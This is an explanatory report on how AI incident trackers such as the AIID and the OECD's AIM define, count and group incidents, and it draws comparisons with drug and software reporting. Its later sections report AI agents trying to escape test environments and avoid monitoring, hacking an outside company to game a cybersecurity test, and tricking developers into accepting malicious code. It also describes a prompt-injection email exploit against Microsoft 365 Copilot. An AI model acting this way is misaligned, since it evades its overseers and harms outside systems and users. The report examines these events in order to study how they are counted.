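# How the Definition, Counting and Labelling of AI Incidents Shape the Patterns Seen in Incident Databases

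## How an AI event becomes a database record

An AI incident database is a public collection of records about events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or came close to it. A typical database includes self-driving car crashes, frauds that used cloned voices, wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches, and court filings with invented citations. Few laws require anyone to disclose such events publicly, so these databases rely mainly on news coverage. Governments, researchers and companies use them to learn which harms are growing, whom they affect and what causes them. The answers depend both on what happened and on earlier decisions about what to count, where one event ends and the next begins, and how to label each one.

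A tracker is a public database or dashboard of AI incidents. A report is a single source document about an event, such as a news article or a court filing. A record is the database entry for one incident, and it may be based on many reports.

### The four trackers

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, grows through submissions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932, about 40 each on average, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most submissions are news articles, and most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for them. Human editors decide what becomes a record. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026)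 tells editors to look for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and a role for AI without which the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way. The editor then searches for an existing record of the same event and opens a new one only if there is none. Editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

Software makes these decisions at the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's expert group on AI incidents develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM takes its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM's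 software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The models then classify each article in an event separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident therefore becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. AIM covers a wide range of events. For example, the entries for 9 November 2026 on the OECD's *AIM* page include Norway's restrictions on new data centres, labelled a hazard because the centres could cause energy shortages.

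The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and is now an open resource independent of government and industry, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that its curators work by hand. The public can report incidents, and *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) lists the press, legal dockets and research reports among the repository's sources. The repository also covers more than discrete accidents, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) notes its emphasis on job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) describe its categories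 for sector, technology, purpose and impact in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its events from the AIID, so it omits any event the AIID misses and is not independent evidence for a trend seen there. A language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI assigns each record a type of risk, a cause and a severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page warns that its team has spot-checked these labels but not yet completed a systematic validation.

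| Tracker | What the figure counts | Figure | Date | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incidents | 1,460 | First half of 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIM | Incidents | 9,218 | First half of 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIM | Hazards | 5,312 | First half of 2026 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| AIM | Incidents and hazards together | About 18,935 | November 2026 | OECD |
| AIAAIC | Incidents; issues | 1,009; 411 | September 2024 | *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* |
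| AIAAIC | Incidents | More than 2,200 | October 2026 | Golpayegani and colleagues |
| MIT tracker | Relabelled AIID incidents | 1,600 | 2026 | MIT AI Risk Initiative |

These totals measure different things. In the first half of 2026 AIM held about ten times as many entries as the AIID, but more than a third of AIM's entries were hazards, and Mengesha and colleagues also found many more duplicates and general trend stories in AIM. In September 2026 the newest record on the AIID's front page (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) was number 1697, but the database holds somewhat fewer records than that because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

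In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as they stood in early September 2026, dropped AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 came only from AIM. AIM alone had listed 9,218 incidents months earlier, so the screening, the merging and the 2016 starting point together removed at least a third of them.

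### Six filters between an event and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a tracker as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Incident 1695 in the AIID passed through all six. Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to have her first appointment with a urologist transcribed by an AI medical scribe. The software added to her record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

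An event can enter a database only if somebody notices the harm. A patient who reads a false sentence about her drug use can recognise the error, but if the scribe had left out a symptom instead, nothing on the page would have alerted her. Harms that are slow, subtle or thinly spread tend to go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, where each applicant sees a single refusal and nobody sees the pattern. Automatic monitoring inside companies does not remove the need for people to notice problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

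Somebody must then attribute the harm to AI. Green could do so because the clinic had asked for her consent to the transcription. A patient who did not know about the scribe would probably have blamed the doctor. Errors in hiring, lending or welfare decisions also stay hidden when the people affected do not know that software was involved. Some surface years later through lawsuits over algorithmic bias, but Mengesha and colleagues rate such cases as only moderately likely to reach a database.

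An event passes the recording filter only if it leaves a lasting trace. Green's complaint concerned a medical record, which is among the most durable kinds of document. A phone call with a cloned voice leaves no trace unless someone records it, and in unregulated trades there may be no institution that keeps files. Logging everything would help investigators, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that logs of user data raise privacy problems.

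Many well-documented harms are never disclosed, because whoever holds the evidence has reason to keep it private. The Australian broadcaster ABC published Green's story on 14 August 2026, but companies seldom disclose their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. Legal duties to report do not necessarily help incident trackers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Governments may also suppress terrorism-related cases for national security reasons.

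After a story is published, a tracker still has to find it. The AIID listed the ABC article under 18 September, five weeks after it appeared. Local news in smaller languages may take much longer to be listed, or may never be. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), an AIID editor describes seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, turning to the local press and working backwards through older coverage. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 records that the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. A chart by country would show a surge there that mostly reflected one editor's reading. The episode also suggests that many other countries would yield a similar number of records if somebody looked.

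Finally, the event must fall within the tracker's scope, which is its own definition of an incident. Green's case meets the AIID's tests because there was a particular event, the software wrote the false claim and the claim harmed a patient. If the urologist had deleted the sentence before anyone relied on it, the editors would probably have treated it as a product error. Long-running patterns without a datable event also fit poorly into a database organized by event, however much evidence there is for them.

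Mengesha and colleagues rank harms by their overall chance of inclusion rather than filter by filter, so assigning a harm to one filter is partly a judgement, and many harms would fail at several. A harm must pass every filter to be recorded, so small differences at each one add up to a large difference in the database. Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another kind has a 70% chance. About 53% of the first kind and 12% of the second would pass all six filters and become records. A tracker would then show more than four cases of the first for every case of the second, even if both were equally common in the world. The favoured kind includes cases where an American chatbot produces something shocking, the exchange goes viral and the company issues a statement, or where a self-driving car kills someone and a regulator investigates.

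### The choices inside a record

Several decisions determine what Green's case contributes to a chart. Inclusion depends on counting a patient's distress over a false note as harm. The record boundary determines whether ten patients with the same false note from the same scribe make one record or ten. Fields limit later analysis, because a tracker without a field for the victim's role cannot separate patients from doctors. Granularity is how finely a field divides cases, so this one might be labelled "false information" or something as narrow as fabricated clinical notes. Cause is harder to settle, because the fault could lie in the speech recognition, in the model that wrote up the conversation or in the checking of the finished note. The labeller may be an editor or a language model, and a second labeller may choose differently. The tracker can later revise any of these rules, and it may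 either update the old records to match or leave them as they were.

### Medicine and software as comparisons

Medicine has faced these problems for decades. Under spontaneous reporting, doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected harms from drugs and devices without having to prove that the product was to blame. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), for drugs and biological products, and the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), for medical devices. Patients and most clinicians report voluntarily, but manufacturers must pass on serious cases that they learn of, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. Analysts search the reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible new hazard and call for investigation. As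 with AI incidents, many harms go unreported, several people may report the same one, publicity increases reporting, and the reports do not show how many people used the product without trouble. However, a FAERS report names an identifiable product, follows a standard form and often comes from somebody close to the patient, whereas an AIID record usually starts with a journalist, and the public may never learn which version of the system was running. The AIID also requires the system to have played a causal role, while an adverse event need only follow the treatment.

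Software engineers record faults in a bug tracker, where users and developers file reports, and developers try to reproduce each fault, mark duplicates, rate the severity and link the change that repaired it. Security flaws that become public can also receive an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the American non-profit MITRE launched in 1999 so that everyone could use the same name for the same flaw. A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers only types of weakness, such as copying an input without checking its size. Kumar and colleagues adopted this separation of records from classifications in their registry of 487 events involving AI agents, where each record keeps a permanent identifier even if its category changes. However, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) observes that vulnerability lists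 describe potential weaknesses, whereas incident databases describe what happened, to whom and with what consequences. Developers can also often rerun a faulty program until they find the line responsible, while AIID editors work from press accounts of events that outsiders usually cannot repeat, involving models that their makers may since have replaced.

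## What counts as an incident

Trackers and lawmakers disagree about whether an event must already have caused harm to count as an incident, and about how serious the harm must be. The same event may therefore be an incident under one definition, a hazard under another and neither under a third.

### Six definitions

The table condenses the wording that Sidhu and colleagues collected, together with the definition of a hazard from the OECD.

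| Term | Must harm have happened? | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AIID "incident" | No, near harm is enough | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated |
| OECD "incident" | Yes | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
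| OECD "hazard" | No | An event that could plausibly lead to any harm on the same list |
| AIAAIC "incident" | No | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and that causes or could cause harm |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | Yes | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
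| California SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Not always | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |

Only AIAAIC's definition requires an incident to be public, though in practice the other trackers also depend on publicity. AIAAIC also covers controversies, which need not be sudden.

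The legal definitions determine who must report and how fast. Under the AI Act, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other reportable event. SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its clause on deception covers events that hurt nobody, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition as SB 53. An earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. None of these laws defines a plain "incident", and the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance that the AI Act contains no duty to report one.

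For high-risk systems, the EU duty to report serious incidents has probably not begun in practice. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, then postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty is in a later chapter, so on paper it may already apply. However, Chapter III contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until they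 apply the duty covers almost nothing. December 2027 is therefore the realistic start, although this is inferred from how the law fits together. Developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley.

### The AIID's five questions

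The AIID's definition is short, and editors apply it mostly through five questions in the guide by Atherton and McGregor. They ask whether there was a specific event, whether AI played a causal role, whether there was a harm or near harm, whether an AI system is identifiable, and whether the evidence is adequate.

If a lawyer files a motion citing cases that an AI tool invented, the filing counts as an incident. It is a specific event with a date and a court, and the tool is identifiable even if nobody knows which model it used. Without the tool, the motion would probably not have contained the false citations. The court and the other side lost time checking them, which is enough harm even if the lawyer later corrects the filing, and the judge's order provides the evidence. If a company's AI project leaks staff data because somebody set the access permissions badly, the AIID leaves the leak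 out despite the harm, since any other project could have leaked the data in the same way.

The question about cause is a version of what lawyers call a but-for test: would this harm probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system? The test is lenient because AI need not be the main cause, and a harm can qualify even if a criminal used a tool that worked exactly as designed. The phrase "in substantially the same way" also lets in harms that could have happened without AI. A fraudster could phone a grandmother and imitate her grandson without any software, but using a cloned voice changes the fraud enough for it to count.

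The but-for test requires a judgement about whether the harm would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) accepts that this is sometimes impossible to determine. The test is especially hard to apply where AI is added to a practice that was already causing harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had held them back until somebody documented a misidentification. They could instead have treated the system's existence as a violation of privacy, but Palestinians might reply that the human operators would impose much the same harms without it, in which case the event would fail the but-for test.

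The same reasoning could exclude a hiring program that copied the prejudices of the recruiters it replaced, since they would have rejected the same applicants. A strict but-for test therefore admits new kinds of harm more readily than harms that people were already causing before AI took over the task. Editors can soften this by treating an automated rejection as different in kind from a human one, but then whether the case counts depends largely on the editor.

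### Near harms, issues and hazards

The AIID counts an event as a near harm when something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This is a sensible way to keep out trivial events, but it means the database cannot show how often built-in safeguards succeed. If every manufacturer fitted an automatic shutdown, near harms of this kind would disappear from the AIID even if the underlying faults remained as common.

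The AIID records risks that have not yet produced an event separately, as issues, much as aviation databases distinguish accidents from less serious incidents. McGregor and colleagues proposed the category after useful reports that did not qualify as incidents had accumulated in the review queue for two years. By 2024 Paeth and colleagues were planning to align issues with the OECD's hazards, but the October 2026 guide still uses the term "issue". The two categories do not match exactly, because the AIID counts near harms as incidents while the OECD defines them as hazards.

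AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the first half of 2026, so counting hazards increases its size by 58%, to 14,530. AIM was ten times as large as the AIID with hazards and 6.3 times as large without them. Neither ratio compares equivalent categories, because the AIID's figure includes near harms. AIM's website displays incidents and hazards as a single total. If hazards made up the same share of the roughly 18,935 entries it showed in November, about 12,000 were incidents.

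AIM's software also applies the boundary loosely. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes research in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) deleted databases and falsified documents. The automated explanation classifies this as harm that the agents directly caused, whereas the AIID by default excludes failures confined to testing. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) summarises a report in which 32% of organisations had suffered breaches through APIs (the interfaces that programs use to exchange data), but the summary identifies no particular breach.

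### Five hard cases

The AIID's guide directly addresses most of the cases below. The other verdicts are interpretations of the definitions, and another reader might dispute some of them.

| Case | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank clerk stops a customer's transfer to a voice-clone fraudster | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Possibly an incident | No | No |
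| A lawyer deletes an invented citation from a draft | At most an issue | At most a hazard | No, it never becomes public | No | No |
| A chatbot goes offline for an afternoon | No, unless consequential harm follows | No, unless a listed harm follows or plausibly could | Possibly, as a "disruption" | Only if a listed serious harm follows | No |
| An audit finds that a lending model refuses one group more often, but identifies no victim | Usually an issue | Incident if it breaches rights law | Doubtful as an incident, since nothing sudden happened | Possibly, if it breaches fundamental-rights law | No |
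| Researchers show that an email could make an AI assistant leak data | Issue | Hazard | Possibly an incident | No | No |

The blocked transfer appears in both large trackers but affects their charts differently. If bank staff became better at spotting cloned voices and stopped half of the frauds that now succeed, AIM's incidents would fall because AIM would count the blocked attempts as hazards instead. The AIID's incidents would stay level if the press covered blocked attempts as often as successful ones. Only AIM's chart would then suggest that the problem was shrinking, though both charts would accurately show what their trackers count.

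If a lawyer notices an invented citation and deletes it, no tracker is likely to record it. This is reasonable, since the lawyer did what lawyers should do, but it means that the many court cases in these databases include only errors that lawyers missed. These cases are not enough to estimate how often the tools invent citations or how much checking helps. A few hundred sanctioned lawyers would be consistent with tools that rarely make errors and users who are careless, but also with tools that make errors constantly and users who nearly always notice them.

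Whether an outage counts as an incident depends on where a database draws the line between inconvenience and harm. Even thousands of complaints that a chatbot is unavailable are not enough for the AIID to count an outage as an incident. An outage that left a hospital unable to read scans could qualify, but only if someone documented the effect on patients. A tracker could therefore miss growing dependence on a few AI services until a failure visibly harmed people.

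In June 2025, researchers demonstrated a real example of the email exploit, in which a crafted message could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues include this in their registry of agent events but mark it as demonstrated rather than realised, because there was no documented harm to any customer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents as events that cause harm, and likewise treats the exploit as a sign of unreliability that could lead to incidents.

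Demonstrations of this kind can make up most of a database. Only 184 of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected involve realised harm, so counting only those records would remove 62% of the registry. Security disclosures and research demonstrations make up 59% of all the records but under 3% of those with realised harm. Restricting a chart to the harmful cases would therefore change it from largely showing what security researchers chose to test to showing attacks and accidents that became public.

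### Harm without an event

The lending audit reports a thinly spread harm, a kind that fits poorly into a database organised by event. The AIID's 2026 guide classifies studies that report a pattern without identifiable cases as issues. Yet Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the database includes some entries about harm to society as a whole, such as a claim that YouTube recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm, so the entry's inclusion depends on the view that political polarisation harms society. An editor following the 2026 guide might well classify a similar study as an issue.

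The OECD's definition accommodates diffuse harm more easily, because it covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, and a breach of rights law can qualify without an identified victim. But AIM still relies on news stories, and diffuse harm often becomes news only when somebody sues. The OECD labels a settlement by Meta over teenagers' mental health an incident, on the grounds that the lawsuit and settlement recognised harm from the company's recommendation systems. That harm would have built up over years, across millions of users. If trackers depend on lawsuits to detect such harm, countries where people readily sue technology companies will appear to have more of it.

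Incident databases can leave out many cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with American users. They found 12 matching records in the AIID for the same year, six of them about individual people. In AIM they found three individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories.

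The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Many of the bad replies may also have done no lasting damage, so not all of them should count as injuries. But the estimate would have to be more than 300,000 times too high for the true number to be as low as the AIID's 12 records. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead of incident reports for harms this private.

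### Why medicine leaves causation until later

An AIID editor has to judge harm and causation together, before a record exists. Medicine separates these judgements. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators and manufacturers, defines an adverse event as any unwanted medical occurrence in a patient who has received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. An adverse reaction is a harmful and unintended response for which a causal link to the drug is at least a reasonable possibility. If a patient in a drug trial falls off a ladder and breaks a leg, the investigators record an adverse event, and someone judges later whether it was also an adverse reaction.

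This is useful if the drug turns out to cause dizziness. Suppose that 12 of 1,000 patients taking it have falls, against 4 of 1,000 taking a placebo. The difference between the groups suggests that the drug is causing falls, although no single fall would. If the investigators had recorded only the falls they already blamed on the drug, they would probably have recorded none, and they would have had nothing to compare in any case.

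If a database admits only cases in which its editors judge that AI contributed to the harm, its records cannot show whether welfare decisions go wrong more often with software than without it. If the editors overlook AI's role in some kind of harm, the database will also lack the cases that might have corrected them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own registry, which contains no comparable systems that did not fail and so cannot be used to estimate what caused the failures.

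The argument for a causal test is that AI has no equivalent of a prescription. A doctor knows who took a drug and when, while billions of people have used general-purpose AI, many of them every day for unrelated things. Without a causal test, a car crash would count as an AI incident if the driver had asked a chatbot for a recipe that morning. AIM's software examines about 1,000 events a day, or some 365,000 a year. It keeps about 10 a day according to one part of the OECD's methodology page, and 30 according to another. AIM presumably rejects many of the rest because they involve no harm, but a tracker that included even a tenth of them would add more entries in a year than AIM has collected since it began.

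The reply is persuasive for trackers that rely on news. Another reason to accept it is that letting in unrelated events would not create a placebo group. A trial can compare falls between groups because investigators follow everyone in both, whereas journalists report the events that interest them. Even in medicine, the doctors and patients who send in spontaneous reports usually do so because they already suspect the product. Software teams can let users file reports first and decide later whether each one describes a real bug, because a developer can often test it.

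The medical approach suits AI where somebody can list the relevant uses. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact, whatever caused the crash. Analysts can judge causation afterwards and compare the results with crashes involving human drivers. In other fields the comparison cases will have to come from outside the incident databases. Trackers could also include more doubtful cases and rate their confidence in the causal link.

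### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

These distinctions became a matter of public argument in September 2026. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving the companies' models. An incident here was a step by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping its isolated test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. The total included failed attempts and some episodes from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), a post published the same day, used the word "toll" in its title, which usually refers to casualties, although the post noted that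 most cases had no known harm.

A number like this depends heavily on how much the companies test, since twice as many tests would produce twice as many "incidents" from the same model. Mills reports that in one set of experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs where it could not otherwise complete the task. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more.

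Some of the episodes would count as incidents under almost any tracker's definition. OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. In the case OpenAI's chief executive called the most severe, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to try to score better on a cybersecurity test. The website Globaia applied the OECD's terms to a test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into a production system, and classed it as an incident because the agents had compromised real systems. That seems correct, since the OECD's definition covers AI in development as well as in use.

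Most of the remainder would not meet the AIID's criteria, because the failures stayed inside testing. Some failures during testing are recorded, however. The AIID's *Incident 1633* concerns 19 unauthorised actions that AI agents took on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating them, including attempts to trick real developers into accepting malicious code. The institute contained the activity and found no resulting harm. The record makes sense as a near harm, because it was the institute that stopped the agents, not their own safeguards. Many of the episodes in the Axios report might qualify on the same grounds if the agents had reached outside systems, though the AIID would not necessarily give each one its own record.

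Fewer cases would meet the legal definitions. A failed escape causes none of the harms that the EU's definition of a serious incident requires. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models extends incident reporting to a model's whole life, including the period before release, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. However, the code does not add to the list of harms. SB 53 could cover a model that deceived its developer to avoid monitoring during ordinary work, if the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. It would not cover deception during tests designed to provoke it.

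The OECD's hazard category is the one that most easily includes an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, because such an agent could plausibly go on to cause harm. AIM cannot list episodes that never reach the news. But if the companies published 10,000 of them and AIM recorded each as a separate hazard, its hazard count would nearly triple from the 5,312 it held in the first half of 2026, while its incident count would not change.

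## One event or many: where a record begins and ends

Every tracker needs a rule for where one event stops and the next begins. If one model made ten thousand escape attempts in the same kind of test, a tracker could reasonably record them as a single long episode. Under the rules now in use, one record can stand for a single invented citation or for half a million wrongful fines.

### How the AIID draws the line

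The AIID adds further news articles, corrected victim counts, lawsuits, fines and apologies to the original record of an event, even if they arrive years later. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, its notice is another report on the same incident. A failure that leads to three lawsuits therefore counts as one incident.

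Failures that keep happening need a different rule, and in 2022 McGregor and colleagues proposed recording them as variants, meaning distinct events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Their example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If somebody reported every misidentification of a Palestinian, writing up each one in full would soon overwhelm the editors. The editors could instead record the first as an incident and list the rest under it as variants. Each variant's number would follow the incident's, so AIID:50.3 would be variant 3 of incident 50. In a blog post about the proposal, McGregor and colleagues also said they hoped to build large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use as safety tests.

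Generative AI has not caused the almost vertical rise in recorded incidents that was expected. The AIID held slightly more than 400 incidents in December 2022, at least 200 of them added that year. It reached 1,460 in the first half of 2026, an average of about 300 new incidents a year, while chatbot use grew far faster. The total probably depends more on how many distinct stories the editors have had time to write up than on how often AI systems fail.

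The test for a variant is also strict. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of two similar events, the guide advises editors to link them as related incidents rather than call one a variant of the other. As a result, the count is larger when the public knows less about the systems involved. Suppose that ten lawyers file motions with invented citations. If all ten admit to using the same chatbot, an editor could open one record and list the other nine filings as variants. If none of them names the tool, the editor cannot establish that it was the same one, and the filings probably become ten records. Editors can also give a repeated event its own record if calling it a variant would hide a distinct actor, place, official response or historical importance, so two careful editors could reach different totals.

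Campaigns are another exception. A coordinated operation can be one incident if the sources describe the same actors using the same tools against the same targets for the same purpose. Under the October 2026 guide, editors may also open a separate record for one event within the campaign if it has, for example, its own date, victim or consequences and somebody might want to look it up. They should not open one for every post or image. The same article can support both the campaign record and the event record, which editors link as related. The separate record helps a reader searching for a particular deepfake, but an analyst who adds up the records counts that deepfake twice.

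Each record needs a single date, so for an ongoing episode editors use the date of the first documented harm. A chart of incidents by date would therefore show a system that harmed people from 2018 to 2026 as one incident in 2018.

### How AIM's software groups the news

AIM checks for earlier records automatically, without an editor. After its language models accept one of Event Registry's clusters of articles as an incident or hazard, another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, writes one summary of three articles from the cluster, each from a different outlet. The software then converts the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of summaries already in AIM.

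The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and about 0 if the texts have little in common. AIM's software selects the ten closest existing summaries, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the event becomes a new entry in AIM. The OECD's description of the method does not define what makes two events the same, so that is left to the model.

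AIM adds articles to an event for up to four days after Event Registry first registers it, which usually captures the peak of the coverage. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The similarity search can still match the new cluster with the old entry, but a story about a trial may read quite differently from one about the death that led to it. The search is also limited to the ten closest entries, so if AIM already holds 50 entries about lawsuits against chatbot companies, the right one may not be among those ten.

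Mengesha and colleagues think the window affects AIM's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or even years after it. A crash may return to the news when the police report comes out, when the family sues and when the company settles, and AIM may then hold four entries for it. The problem is worst for serious harms, which are the most likely to lead to trials and inquiries.

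### Three difficult cases

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is hard for any incident tracker to record. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. An algorithm that treated a second nationality as a risk factor was partly to blame. The affair brought down the government in January 2021. The AI Incident Database has one record for all of this, Incident 101, and its *Dutch families* page lists six reports and a date of 1 September 2018.

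Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the Dutch childcare benefits system came into use. The end date is also unclear, because many of the children went into foster care and the damage to their families continued. They also describe the tension between creating a single umbrella record and creating one for each family. Even 20,000 family records would have outnumbered the rest of the AIID by more than ten to one, and this case would have dominated charts of AI harm based on the database. A single record is the better choice for a general database, but it means that readers can infer almost nothing about the number of people harmed from the number of records.

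AIM's rules would probably split the same scandal by date. Amnesty's October 2021 statement came nine months after the government resigned, far outside AIM's four-day window. Each wave of news could have become a separate entry unless the model linked it to the others.

Three AIM entries from early 2026, all about the Netherlands, show how unequal single entries can be. OECD's *Dutch AI-Powered Parking Scanners Issue Hundreds of Thousands of Wrongful Fines* (2026) covers camera cars that lead to more than 500,000 unjustified fines a year. OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) concerns a tool that had been producing flawed assessments of offenders since 2018, although the entry dates from February 2026. OECD's *Dutch Privacy Authority Warns of Rising AI Risks and Urges Immediate Regulation* (2026) reports a regulator's warning that mentions past scandals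 but describes no particular event. Each adds one to the total of incidents and hazards that AIM displays. If AIM opened an entry for every wrongful parking fine, one year of these fines would produce about 26 times as many entries as AIM held in November 2026.

Driver-assistance crashes raise the opposite problem, since each crash is a clear event but many look alike. Paeth and colleagues mention several AIID records about Tesla cars. Incident 434 is a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, braked suddenly. In Incident 145, the company's Autopilot system mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. The causes differ, so neither is a variant of the other. Incident 711 concerns a new investigation by the US road-safety regulator after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A single record can therefore relate to more than a dozen fatal crashes or to one perception error.

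Under the current guide, an editor would usually add an investigation into known crashes to the existing records as a later development. This works only if the crashes already have records, and Paeth and colleagues observe that press reports and investigations often group such accidents without the technical details needed to tell them apart. Software updates add another difficulty, because someone must decide whether a car is still the same system after an update.

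AIM's software might merge two of these crashes because their summaries are nearly identical, and it might split one crash into several entries as the case moves through the courts. These errors could partly cancel out in a yearly total, but they would still distort a trend if, for instance, journalists stopped covering ordinary crashes while continuing to follow the lawsuits.

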